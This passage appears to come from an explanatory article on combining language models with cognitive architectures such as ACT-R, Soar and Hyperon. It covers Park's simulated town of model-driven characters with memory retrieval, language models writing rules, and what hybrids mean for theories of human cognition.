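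The reverse arrangement puts a language model at the centre and adds memories around it. Rosenbloom cites work by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, who in 2023 built a small simulated town whose 25 characters each ran on a language model. A program saved each character's observations as sentences. It retrieved those that were recent, important or relevant to the current situation, and periodically had the model draw general conclusions from them. Retrieval by recency and relevance resembles how ACT-R and Soar retrieve stored facts, but the language model still chose nearly everything the characters did.

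Language models can also help by writing an architecture's content. A tool that wrote thousands of reliable rules would address the main weakness of cognitive systems, and people could still read the rules. The ChatGPT translations by Ganeriwala and colleagues needed only two or three rounds of correction on average, but translating a counting program is a very small start.

A language model fits awkwardly into a theory of the human mind. If one replaced ACT-R's declarative memory, ACT-R would answer far more questions correctly, but its equations for recall and forgetting would no longer apply. The hybrid would also have more knowledge than any person. It would be a less faithful model of human cognition and would lose the clarity that Rosenbloom considers the chief advantage of cognitive systems.

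Builders of AGI have less reason to object to hybrids, and Goertzel's team already plans to combine language models with Hyperon. Hybrids could also help answer Laird's question of whether Soar lacks common sense because it lacks knowledge or because it lacks mechanisms. If Soar could turn a language model's answers into its own chunks and facts, and then manage without the language model, it would have lacked only knowledge. If it had to keep querying the language model, the fault would more likely lie in the architecture.
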